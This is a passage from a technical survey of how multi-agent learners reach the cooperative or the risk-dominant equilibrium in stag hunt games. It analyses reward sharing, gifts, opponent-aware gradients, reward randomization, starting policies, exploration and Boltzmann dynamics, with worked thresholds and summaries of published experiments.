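With this kind of update, a 50/50 start leads to stag whenever the average of the two agents' thresholds is below 1/2. In the running example, this means that the two values of α must sum to more than 1/3, so one agent with α = 0.4 and another with α = 0 reach stag just as two agents with α = 0.2 do.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the theorem with a = 2 and c = d = 1, and varied the payoff b for hunting stag alone. They trained pairs of policy gradient learners from random starting policies for 400 rounds, averaged behaviour over the last 50 and repeated this 300 times. In each pair, neither, one or both of the agents were prosocial (α = 0.5). Selfish pairs did badly when b was low. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but it did not guarantee that the pair would hunt stag.

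The thresholds show why sharing reward does not guarantee stag. A selfish agent's threshold is (1 − b)/(2 − b), where b is the payoff for hunting stag alone, and α = 0.5 halves it. Two prosocial agents then have thresholds below 1/2 for any b, but random starting policies can still fall below them. With one prosocial agent, the average of the two thresholds is below 1/2 only if b is above −1, so a 50/50 start leads to hare when b is below −1.

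The theorem also implies that a designer who wants only their own agent to earn more can gain by having it learn partly from its partner's reward, because the partner then learns to hunt stag. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a population in which the degree of altruism evolves. In the stag hunt with a = 3, b = 0 and d = 1, the most altruistic agents always cooperate. The others cooperate with them but randomise among themselves, so they earn less and eventually die out.

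All this depends on the partner adapting. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that an agent does better to stay selfish if its partner will not learn to hunt stag. Against a partner that keeps hunting stag half the time, an agent with α = 0.5 hunts stag and averages 2, whereas a selfish agent hunts hare and averages 2.5. Against a partner that always hunts hare, an agent with α = 0.5 still learns to hunt hare. An agent with α above 2/3 keeps hunting stag alone, as a Kant-Q agent would after training with a copy of itself.

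### Networks and weak links

Peysakhovich and Lerer then placed five agents on a network, comparing a star, in which four outer agents are connected only to a central one, with a network in which every agent is connected to every other. Each agent chose one action per round, played it against all its neighbours and received the average payoff.

On the star, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group learned to hunt stag. If the outer agents start with the same policy, a star behaves much like a pair, because each outer agent's reward depends on the centre alone and the centre responds to the outer agents' average behaviour. Once the centre hunts stag often enough, hunting stag becomes the better reply for all four.

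In the fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence because it was only one of each other agent's four partners. With the payoffs of the running example, suppose one agent always hunts stag and the others do so with probability p. A selfish agent's partners then hunt stag with average probability (1 + 3p)/4, which exceeds 2/3 only when p is above 5/9. Even an agent that always hunts stag therefore lowers the others' threshold only from 0.67 to 0.56, and a 50/50 start still leads them to hare.

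Prosociality helped least in the weak-link game. Each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and its payoff is A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If A is above 1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same effort, and the best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 5. A prosocial agent learned from a combination of its own reward and the group's average reward. Over 100 repetitions, the players coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when all five were prosocial and A was high.

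In this game, an agent that raises its effort by one level lowers its own payoff by 1. The increase adds A to everyone's payoff if the other four agents have all chosen at least the new level, but usually they have not. A selfish agent gains on average if the probability that they have is above 1/A. For an agent that gives equal weight to its own reward and the group average, the threshold falls to 0.6/A.

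If everyone starts by choosing among the six effort levels at random, the chance that four others all choose at least level 1 is 48%. The chance falls to 6% for level 3, about 1% for level 4, and less than 0.1% for level 5. With A = 5, a selfish agent needs a 20% chance to benefit on average from moving up a level, and a prosocial one needs 12%, so at first both lose by moving from 2 to 3. Training on the group's total reward would lower the requirement to 4%, but agents would still lose at first by moving from 3 to 4. The agents therefore learn to avoid the highest efforts before they have had much chance to find out what everyone would earn by choosing them together.

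### When everyone has to hunt

The same difficulty appears in a stag hunt that succeeds only if all N agents take part. Suppose stag pays a if everyone hunts it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays d. If each of the others hunts stag with probability p, they all do so with probability p^(N−1). A selfish agent does better with stag when a·p^(N−1) exceeds d, so its threshold is

p = (d/a)^(1/(N−1)).

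Under the common reward, agents that all follow the same policy average J(p) = a·p^N + d(1 − p). The derivative is N·a·p^(N−1) − d, and it is zero at

p = (d/(N·a))^(1/(N−1)).

The common reward includes the gain to all N agents when one more hunter completes the group, which divides d/a by N. But because of the root, both dividing points still move towards 1 as the group grows. The table uses a = 20 and d = 12, the payoffs of a ten-agent stag hunt for language models in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026).

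| Agents | Selfish threshold | Common-reward dividing point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

With two hunters, the common reward always leads a 50/50 start to stag. With these payoffs, it leads to hare in groups of four or more. In a group of ten that starts at 50/50, any given agent finds the other nine all hunting stag in an average of one round in 512. If that agent switches from hare to stag, the group gains 200 in those rounds, or about 0.4 per round on average, but loses the 12 that the agent would have earned from hare in every round. The common reward therefore leads the group to hare, even though each agent would earn 20 instead of 12 if they all hunted stag.

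Sharing even more of the reward lowers the threshold further, but slowly. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use a rule in which each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Keeping everything is s = 1, and s = 1/N is equivalent to the common reward. Under this rule, the threshold in the all-or-nothing hunt is

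p = (s·d/a)^(1/(N−1)).

To bring it down to 1/2 for ten agents, each would have to keep only about 0.3% of its own reward. Stag is the better choice whatever the others do only if s is 0, because an agent that hunts stag in vain gives up its hare without benefiting anyone. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest transfers that make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. They found that the size of these transfers depends on how the agents affect one another. In some games the required share does not rise with the number of agents if each can choose which agents to share with, while in others large groups must share almost everything.

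Sharing on that scale makes learning harder. When an agent's actions have little effect on the others, their rewards mostly add noise to its own, and Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that this may slow learning. If the rewards of N agents fluctuate independently and by the same amount, their sum fluctuates √N times as much as one of them. An agent then needs about N times as many samples to detect an effect on its own reward. In the two-player stag hunt, however, sharing reduces the variation in a stag hunter's reward. In the running example, the hunter's own reward is either 4 or 0, while the average of the two players' rewards is either 4 or 1.5.

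Willis and colleagues (2025) also note that agents trained on a team reward can become "lazy" because they cannot tell which of them earned it. Their experiments suggest that equal sharing is not always necessary. They trained agents selfishly in simulated games about shared resources and public goods, then gradually increased the share of reward that each gave away. In one game with seven agents, the average total reward rose from 295 when agents kept 33% of their own rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. Equal sharing would have left them 14%. These games are not stag hunts, but the jump shows that a small change in how much agents share can move learners from one kind of outcome to another.

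### Gifts and bonuses

Somebody has to impose a mixed reward on the agents. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let selfish agents transfer reward themselves. Each agent simultaneously chooses between stag and hare and decides whether to give its partner a fixed amount γ. The giver loses exactly what the partner receives, so the total reward stays the same.

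In a one-round game, an agent earns more by keeping the gift, whatever its partner does. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that nobody gives at a pure equilibrium and that the game has the same pure equilibria with gifts as without them. Any benefit from gifts must therefore come during learning, and the agents should have stopped giving by the end of it.

The experiments used Peysakhovich and Lerer's payoffs, a = 2 and c = d = 1, with three values of b and a gift of 10. For each game, the researchers trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners from 1,024 random starting points. The last two columns show how many runs ended at stag. The table also includes the thresholds for selfish agents and for agents with α = 0.5.

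| b | p*(0) | p*(0.5) | Stag without gifts | Stag with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped most where the penalty for hunting alone was largest, but about four in five runs still ended at hare. In the game with b = −2, gifts made results slightly worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger number of actions the agents had to explore. The benefit also shrank in larger groups. With b = −6 and everyone connected to everyone else, gifts raised the success rate from 7.8% to 12.1% for three agents and from 5.1% to 7.4% for four. When pairs played ten rounds in a row and could see each other's last action, gifts raised the rate from zero to 19.7%.

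Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that gifts reduce the risk of hunting stag. This seems inconsistent with the one-round game, where the recipient gets the partner's gift whichever action it takes. A gift raises the recipient's rewards for stag and hare by the same amount, so p* does not change.

Their calculations with exact policy gradients suggest a different mechanism. Suppose b = −6 and both agents choose stag without a gift with probability 0.35, hare without a gift with probability 0.15, and stag or hare with a gift with probability 0.25 each. The partner then hunts stag with probability 0.6, well below the threshold of 0.88. Ignoring gifts received, stag without a gift earns −1.2 and hare without a gift earns 1. Both are far above the average over all four actions, which is about −5.3 because the agent gives away 10 half of the time.

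A policy gradient method that represents the policy by one score per action raises each score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage over the average. This product is 0.35 × 4.1, or about 1.4, for stag and 0.15 × 6.3, or about 0.9, for hare. The agent becomes more likely to hunt stag relative to hare only because it already chose stag more often and is moving away from a low-reward action. Deep Q-learners do not update this way, so the mechanism does not explain the results in the table.

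Another alternative to sharing is a bonus for joint success. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents that schedule the use of household appliances receive an extra reward only when both sides cooperate. They tended towards the worse equilibrium without the bonus and found the better one more often with it. In a stag hunt, a bonus k for hunting stag together raises a to a + k and lowers the threshold to (d − b)/(a + k + d − b − c). In the running example, a bonus of 1 lowers the threshold to 1/2, as α = 1/6 does, but matching α = 0.5 takes a bonus of 9. An agent that hunts stag alone gets no bonus, so a bonus of this kind can't bring the threshold to zero or give an agent an incentive to cooperate with a partner that never does.

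### Learning without seeing the partner's reward

To compute a mixed reward, an agent needs to know what its partner received. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) replaces that information with an estimate. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions. It then estimates the partner's value by applying its own value estimates with the roles reversed, and adds the result to its own value with an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 corresponds roughly to α = 0.5. The method assumes that both players' payoffs have the same structure, although it also worked when the payoff amounts differed.

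The researchers tested it in a repeated stag hunt with a = 4, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 2, where p* is 3/4 for selfish agents and 1/4 at α = 0.5. In self-play, their agents reached the maximum total of 8 per round and stayed there in all five runs. Copies of PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, learned from their own rewards and ended up hunting hare, for a total of 4 per round.

QMIX, which trains agents on their total reward, also failed to reach the best outcome. Both hunters choosing hare is a local optimum of the total reward in this game, because the total falls from 4 to 2 if only one switches to stag. QMIX also assumes that the ranking of an agent's actions does not depend on what the other agent does. That assumption is false in a stag hunt, so the failure is not evidence against reward sharing in general.

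Morri and colleagues then paired an agent that always followed its cooperative policy with a selfish PPO learner. They describe the cooperative agent as easily exploited, but the size of its loss depended on the game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, the cooperative agent averaged 0.7 per round and the PPO learner 3.7. In the stag hunt, they averaged 2.9 and 3.8. The players would earn these stag hunt averages if they hunted stag together in about 78% of rounds and the cooperative agent hunted stag alone in the rest. The selfish learner also earned less than it would have if they had always hunted stag together, so the stag hunt losses came mostly from incomplete coordination rather than exploitation.

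To protect the cooperative agent, the researchers gave it a second policy that tries to lower its partner's reward. The agent keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it expects from a cooperator. When that total passes a limit, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation. With this rule, the pair's total reward in the stag hunt rose to 8.00 when the agent had learned both policies beforehand and to 7.98 when it learned them while playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pair's total reward reached 5.99 out of a possible 6 in both cases.

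## How the starting policy decides the outcome

With fixed payoffs and a fixed update rule, the equilibrium that learners reach depends on their starting policies and on chance during training. Even when all learners follow the gradient of their own reward, one shared policy and two separate policies have different probabilities of starting in the stag basin.

### One shared policy or two separate ones

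A shared policy reaches stag if its starting probability of playing stag is above p*. If that probability is chosen uniformly at random, the policy reaches stag with probability 1 − p*, which is 1/3 in the running example.

Two independent learners start from a point in a square, with stag probabilities p and q. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed learners that adjust these probabilities directly, in proportion to the gradient. In the notation of the stag hunt, their equations are

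- rate of change of p = (a + d − b − c)(q − p*)
- rate of change of q = (a + d − b − c)(p − p*).

Each learner's speed and direction depend on how far its partner is from the threshold. Adding the two equations shows that p + q − 2p* grows in proportion to its own size, so the average of the two probabilities keeps moving away from p*. Subtracting them shows that the difference p − q shrinks. The learners become more alike as they move, and they end at stag if their average starts above p* and at hare if it starts below. The dividing line is therefore

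p + q = 2p*.

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so Singh and colleagues drop any part of an update that would take them outside this range. This does not move the dividing line, because it only happens when both learners are already on the same side of p*. An update can push a learner past 1 only if its partner is above p*, and past 0 only if its partner is below p*.

The earlier pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.5 has a sum of 1.4, slightly more than 2p* = 1.33, so it ends at stag. Initially, the first learner moves towards hare at a rate of 0.5, while the second moves towards stag at a rate of 0.7. By the time the second learner reaches 2/3, the first has fallen only to about 0.83, and from then on both rise.

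When p* is at least one half, the starting points that lead to stag form a right-angled triangle in one corner of the square. Its two short sides each have length 2(1 − p*), so its area is 2(1 − p*)². In the running example, 2/9 of the starting points lead to stag, compared with 1/3 for a shared policy. Only a quarter of the starts with one learner above p* and one below lead to stag, because a learner can start at most 1/3 above p* but up to 2/3 below it.

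The difference grows with the risk of hunting stag alone. With a = 4, c = 3, d = 1 and b = −5, p* is 6/7. A shared policy then reaches stag from 1/7 of starts (14%), and two separate learners reach it from 2/49 (4%). When p* is below one half, separate learners reach stag from a share 1 − 2p*² of starts, which is more than a shared policy does. If a rises to 6 in the running example, p* is 2/5, and separate learners reach stag from 68% of starts, compared with 60% for a shared policy.

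Separate learners thus favour the risk-dominant equilibrium more strongly than a shared policy does, because their outcome depends on the average of two random draws, which tends to be closer to one half than a single draw. The effect increases with group size. If every agent plays against every other and receives its average payoff, the same algebra applies, and the group reaches stag only if the average starting probability exceeds p*. With p* = 2/3, the chance of this is 17% for three agents, 10% for five and 3% for ten.

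The dividing line also depends on how learners change their policies in response to a payoff difference. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) calculated the basins for two replicator learners in a stag hunt whose threshold is also 2/3. The replicator dynamic multiplies each learner's rate of change by p(1 − p), so a learner that is nearly certain of its action changes slowly. The dividing line becomes a curve, and the stag basin covers 0.2636 of the square instead of 0.2222.

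When a pair starts at 0.95 and 0.35, direct updates lead to hare because the sum of 1.3 is below 1.33. Under the replicator dynamic, the same pair reaches stag. The first learner moves towards hare at a rate of only 0.045, while the second moves towards stag at 0.19 and passes the threshold before the first falls below it. Neural policies usually choose between actions with a softmax, which converts the network's scores into probabilities. A plain policy gradient on these scores contains the square of p(1 − p) as a factor, which enlarges the stag basin to about 0.30. These differences don't change the outcome for a shared policy, since a change of speed cannot take it across p*.

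### Policies that start near 50/50

Drawing starting policies uniformly at random is convenient for comparing basins of attraction, but neural policies rarely start that way. A new network usually has small random weights in its last layer, so it gives the two actions similar scores and chooses each about half the time.

Risk dominance is decisive here because an untrained copy of the network plays each action about half the time, and the risk-dominant action is by definition the best response to a partner who plays 50/50. The first updates therefore already move the policy towards the equilibrium in which both players choose that action.

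A large stag basin is of little use if training does not start inside it. If starting probabilities follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a shared policy in the running example would start above 2/3 less than once in 2,000 runs, and the average of two separate learners would do so about once in a million. Under the same bell curve, raising p* from 0.45 to 0.55 would cut a shared policy's chance of reaching stag from 84% to 16%. With uniform starts, the chance would fall only from 55% to 45%.

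A designer can avoid the problem by choosing a different starting policy. One way is to train the policy with a scripted partner that always hunts stag, until the policy hunts stag more than two thirds of the time. Self-play then leads it to hunt stag every time.

The starting point also affects how well policies from different training runs work together. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-player vote. If all three vote alike, each gets 0; otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1. Self-play that starts near 50/50 can settle on either vote, and a policy that has learned one loses 1 every round when it plays with two that have learned the other. In the running example with uniform starts, two policies from separate self-play runs would fail to match 4/9 of the time. With starts near 50/50, they would nearly always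 match, though both would play hare.

### How rarely random starts find stag

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper bound on how often two policy gradient learners find stag. Let ε (here not the exploration rate) be the ratio of the two losses from deviating alone, so that a − c = ε(d − b), and suppose ε is between 0 and 1. According to their Theorem 1, learners that start from uniformly random probabilities reach stag with probability at most

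(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²).

This expression equals 1 − p*². Dividing the numerator and denominator of the threshold by d − b gives p* = 1/(1 + ε), so 1 − p*² = 1 − 1/(1 + ε)², which is the bound. The proof uses only the fact that two learners end at hare if they both start below p*, which happens with probability p*². It counts every other start as a possible success.

The bound is therefore loose. In the running example it is 5/9, whereas the exact probability for direct updates is 2/9. The ratio of the bound to the exact probability grows as stag becomes riskier, because for small ε the bound is about 2ε and the exact probability is about 2ε². Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of restarts needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. For separate learners with direct updates, it grows in proportion to 1/ε².

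They also trained agents with PPO on four stag hunts with a = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, in which the payoff for hunting stag alone fell from −5 to −100. The table shows what the formulas give for these games.

| b | p* | One shared policy | Two separate learners | Upper bound from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 14% | 4.1% | 27% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 4.5% | 0.41% | 8.9% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 1.9% | 0.07% | 3.8% |
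| −100 | 0.990 | 1.0% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

The PPO agents rarely reached stag, and less often as the penalty grew. This trend agrees with the formulas, but ten runs per game are too few to test the percentages. The percentages also assume that starting policies are drawn uniformly, while a neural policy that starts near 50/50 would need much luck during training to reach any of these thresholds.

### Training on random payoffs

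Tang and colleagues' solution is to draw new payoffs instead of new starting policies. They call it reward randomization, and it works as follows.

1. Draw random values for a, b, c and d.
2. Train a pair of policies on the game with these payoffs.
3. Repeat with new payoffs until there are N pairs.
4. Test every pair in the original game and keep the best one.
5. If necessary, continue training this pair in the original game.

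The procedure does not use the original payoffs until the fourth step, so the danger of hunting stag alone does not affect how often the procedure produces a pair of stag hunters. By Theorem 2, if the payoffs are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and the starting probabilities from 0 to 1, at least one of the N pairs reaches stag with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N.

The estimate of 0.6 is slightly too optimistic. The outcome in a random game depends on the signs of a − c and d − b, and the four combinations of signs are equally likely.

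- Stag is the better action whatever the partner does, and both learners end at stag.
- Hare is always better, and both end at hare.
- Matching is better, and by symmetry half of the starts lead to stag.
- Doing the opposite of the partner is better, and the learners end with one at stag and the other at hare.

The chance of success is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 per game, and the chance of failure is 0.625. The proof gives 0.6 because it counts a run as successful whenever both learners initially become more likely to hunt stag. This can also happen in games where it is better to differ, but in those games one learner later becomes less likely to hunt stag.

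The correction hardly affects the conclusion. Ten random games are enough for a 99% chance of finding stag. Reaching the same chance by restarting from random policies in the stag hunt with b = −100 would take about 470 runs with a shared policy and about 24,000 with separate learners that use direct updates.

Tang and colleagues also tried the method on a ten-round stag hunt with b = −50, in which agents see both players' previous actions. Two agents that always hunt stag together earn a combined 80. Agents trained on the original payoffs hunted hare and earned 20. Agents trained on a game that pays 4 for hunting stag together and nothing for anything else earned 74.8 in the original game without further training. The threshold of that altered game is zero, so almost any starting policy leads to stag.

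Other altered payoffs did much worse. A pair trained in a game that rewarded agents only for choosing different actions also mismatched in every round of the original game, losing 470 in total. The method therefore depends on the final test to discard such policies.

That test requires a criterion for the best outcome and access to the original game. In a one-round stag hunt, comparing a with d would give the same answer. Reward randomization is more useful when nobody can list the candidate strategies in advance, as in the grid worlds and the online game Agar.io, where Tang and colleagues also tested it. Once reward randomization has led the agents to stag, ordinary training on the original payoffs keeps them playing it.

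### Anticipating what the partner will learn

Another approach keeps the payoffs the same and changes the update rule. An opponent-aware learner considers how its current behaviour will affect what its partner learns next, which a learner that follows the gradient of its own reward does not do.

In the stag hunt, this consideration always favours stag. If one hunter becomes more likely to hunt stag, its partner's next update moves further towards stag by an amount proportional to η(a + d − b − c), where η is the partner's step size. The partner's shift towards stag raises the first hunter's expected reward at the rate p(a − b) + (1 − p)(c − d), which is also the difference between the common-reward and own-reward gradients. The extra term in the opponent-aware update is the product of these two expressions. In the running example, it is 3η(3p + 1).

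An opponent-aware agent is still selfish, but it accounts for how its partner responds to what it does, which adds 3η(3p + 1) to its update. At a 50/50 start, the own-reward gradient is −0.5 and the extra term is 7.5η. If both hunters include this term, any η above 1/15 turns them towards stag.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one such algorithm, Meta-MAPG, in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*. Meta-MAPG adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning correction accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction accounts for how that policy affects its partner's later updates.

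The researchers trained pairs of agents from a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies in a one-round stag hunt. The share of pairs that reached stag rose from 27.0% with the ordinary gradient to 42.6% with Meta-MAPG. Of the 441 starting points, 72 switched from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, and none switched the other way. The gains were close to the ordinary gradient's boundary between failure and success, where a small change of direction is enough to take a pair across.

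Shcherbinin and colleagues tested each correction separately to find out which was responsible, using the same 100 random seeds for every method. The table shows how often agents learned to cooperate in the stag hunt and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

| Method | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
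| Peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both corrections | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning correction accounts for the whole gain in the stag hunt. An ordinary policy gradient with steps of the same average size reached stag from only 27.2% of starts, so larger steps do not explain the gain. Giving the corrections more weight enlarged the basin further, to 62.8% of starts at the highest setting.

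Such a correction does not generally disappear at an equilibrium, so agents that keep using it may settle near an equilibrium of the original game instead of on it. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose applying the correction early in training and then reducing it to zero. They prove that if the agents are close enough to the desired equilibrium by then, the ordinary gradient leads them to it.

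In the stag hunt, the schedule made no clear difference. Over 80 seeds, agents reached stag in 42.5% of runs with the schedule, 41.25% when the correction stayed on, and 31.25% with the ordinary gradient. This is probably because the correction pushes towards a corner of the square, and it cannot move the agents any further once both always hunt stag.

The benefit did not clearly carry over to neural networks. The researchers trained 25 seeds per method on several tasks, including a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two cooks on either side of a counter must work together to make soup. The average score was 4.8 with the peer-learning correction, 3.1 with standard PPO and 2.7 with both corrections, but the median was zero for every method. One run that scored 117 accounted for almost all of the peer-learning average, and the other 24 averaged about 0.1. When the researchers switched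 the corrections off partway through training, none of the 25 runs learned the task. The methods did not differ reliably on the remaining tasks, and in a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma all agents defected.

### Changing preferences gradually

How quickly agents adopt what they have learned can also move the boundary between basins. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026), Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues studied Q-learners that keep their behaviour fixed for a long batch of rounds while they estimate the value of each action against the partner's current policy. After each batch, an agent can replace its old estimates with the new ones or move only part of the way towards them. Designers usually choose partial updates because they make learning more stable.

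The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents remember only whether both cooperated in the previous round. For a range of payoffs, discount factors and exploration rates, it has two equilibria. Either both agents always defect, or both play a version of grim trigger, which cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects otherwise. Always defecting corresponds to hare in Skyrms's analysis of the repeated game, and grim trigger corresponds to stag, although the learners can also play two other strategies.

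Gradual updating does not change the equilibria, because each strategy's best reply stays the same. If agents adopt their new estimates completely, they reach grim trigger from a quarter of starting policies and mutual defection from the rest. Martucci and colleagues prove that with gradual updates, the share that leads to grim trigger always lies between 1/16 and 3/4.

The mechanism is easiest to follow when one agent starts with grim trigger and the other always defects. Each then does better by switching to the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. With complete updates, each agent is equally likely to switch first. With gradual updates, an agent switches only once it no longer prefers its old strategy. This happens sooner if the preference started weak or if the other strategy is much more valuable.

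Let G be the defector's gain in estimated long-run value from cooperating after mutual cooperation, and L the grim trigger player's gain from defecting there. Martucci and colleagues calculate that, with very small updates, such a pair reaches grim trigger with probability G/(2L) if G is at most L, and 1 − L/(2G) otherwise.

The same reasoning applies to the one-round stag hunt. If one learner prefers stag and the other hare, the hare hunter would gain a − c = 1 by switching, and the stag hunter would gain d − b = 2. The formula gives a 1/4 chance of stag. Two direct gradient learners that start on opposite sides of the threshold also reach stag from 1/4 of those starts. In both cases, the learner with more to gain from switching moves faster.

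Gradual updating can therefore favour either equilibrium. Martucci and colleagues simulated two prisoner's dilemmas, both with b = 0 and c = 1. For most combinations of discount factor and exploration rate, the formula favoured grim trigger when a was 0.7 and d was 0.2, but defection when a was 0.8 and d was 0.5. With very small updates, the simulated results matched the formula well, and in one setting the share of starts that led to grim trigger rose from 25% to around 60%. The simulations used exact values for every strategy, so they leave out the errors real learners make when estimating values from a limited number of rounds.

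## How exploration and attitudes to risk shift the outcome

Two agents that have learned to hunt stag will still sometimes fail to coordinate if they keep exploring. Each occasionally hunts hare at random, which lowers its partner's reward as much as a deliberate choice would. How much this matters depends on the exploration rate, the payoffs, and how much weight a learner gives to bad outcomes.

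### How much exploration the stag equilibrium can survive

Suppose a partner prefers stag but acts uniformly at random with probability ε. Half of its random actions are stag, so it hunts stag with probability 1 − ε/2. Stag remains the better reply as long as this exceeds p*, which means

ε < 2(1 − p*).

The limit is 2/3 in the running example, so ordinary amounts of exploration do no harm. It is much lower when hunting stag alone is dangerous. The table uses a = 4, c = 3 and d = 1, as in the games Tang and colleagues used to test reward randomization.

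| b | p* | Exploration limit |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 0.286 (2/7) |
| −20 | 0.955 | 0.091 |
| −50 | 0.981 | 0.038 |
| −100 | 0.990 | 0.020 |

A common setting is ε = 0.05, which rules out stag in the last two games. The partner hunts hare in only 2.5% of rounds, but with b = −100 this lowers the average reward for stag to 1.4, while hare averages 2.95. Two Q-learners that started by hunting stag would both switch to hare.

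Hare persists under any amount of exploration in these games, because a hare hunter that explores still hunts stag at most half the time, which is below p*. If p* is less than 1/2, stag persists under any amount of exploration, and hare persists only while ε is below 2p*. Exploration therefore favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) gives the same reason why simple learners with random perturbations may end at hare, which is the loss to one agent when the other deviates.

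The limit on ε also shrinks as groups grow. In the all-or-nothing hunt with a = 20 and d = 12, an agent needs all its partners to hunt stag. If they all prefer stag, stag is the better reply for ε up to 0.11 in a group of ten, but only up to 0.01 in a group of a hundred.

Designers often start with ε = 1 and lower it during training, but this does not solve the problem. While ε is 1, each agent's partner plays 50/50, so in the running example both agents already prefer hare when exploration falls. Their partners' more predictable play then only reinforces that preference. Low exploration helps agents stay at a stag equilibrium they have already reached, but it does not help them reach one. Shared random actions, as in Kant-Q's fishery experiment, avoid this problem because two agents that prefer the same action never mismatch.

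*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) estimates when a cooperative equilibrium in a repeated game is more stable than mutual defection. Exploration disturbs both equilibria equally, so their relative stability depends on the gap between the estimated values of the actions, which a disturbance would have to reverse. By this heuristic calculation, agents that explore more must put more weight on future rewards for cooperation to dominate. The learning rate does not affect this condition.

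### Choosing actions by temperature

An agent that explores with a fixed ε makes a costly mistake as often as a cheap one. In Boltzmann exploration, also called softmax, the probability of an action depends on its estimated value. If Q(stag) and Q(hare) are the two estimates, the agent hunts stag with probability

p = e^(Q(stag)/T) / (e^(Q(stag)/T) + e^(Q(hare)/T)).

The temperature T controls how much the agent explores. As T approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost evenly between the two actions.

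Kianercy and Galstyan (2012), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, studied what happens when two such agents learn together. They assumed that each agent samples its actions many times between small changes of policy, which turns Q-learning into a smooth process. For two agents with the same policy in a stag hunt, the rate of change of p is proportional to

p(1 − p) × [(a + d − b − c)(p − p*) − T·ln(p/(1 − p))].

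The first term in the square brackets is the payoff advantage of stag. The second pulls the policy towards 50/50, more strongly at higher temperatures. The policy stops changing when the two terms cancel, which happens when

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + d − b − c)(p − p*)/T)).

This is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In it, each player responds to the other's probabilities by taking better actions more often, but not always the best one. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that when T is above zero, the learners always converge to such an equilibrium rather than cycling.

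In the running example, the exponent is −(3p − 2)/T. The table shows the solutions at several temperatures. When there are three solutions, the middle one is unstable and separates the basins of attraction of the other two.

| T | Near hare | Boundary | Near stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.00005 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.35 | 0.003 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.20 | none | none |
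| 10 | 0.49 | none | none |

As T rises, the boundary moves up and the stag equilibrium moves down until they meet at a critical temperature of about 0.32. Above that temperature, only the equilibrium on the hare side remains.

### Why cooling leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium

In a stag hunt with p* above 1/2, agents that start with a high temperature and lower it slowly always end at hare, even though they try both actions before they commit. This result has been proved.

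1. Between 1/2 and p*, neither term in the square brackets is positive, and they are never both zero. Stag earns less than hare because the partner hunts stag too rarely, and the temperature pulls the policy down towards 1/2. The probability of stag therefore falls throughout this interval, and a policy below 1/2 can never rise above it, whatever the temperature.
2. Above the critical temperature, the only equilibrium is below 1/2, so every policy ends up there if the temperature stays high for long enough.
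3. Below 1/2 there is exactly one equilibrium at each temperature. As T falls to zero, it moves to p = 0, and the policy follows it.

Even a sudden drop in temperature leads to hare, because a policy that is below 1/2 when exploration stops is also below p*. If p* is below 1/2, cooling leads to stag by the same argument with the two actions exchanged.

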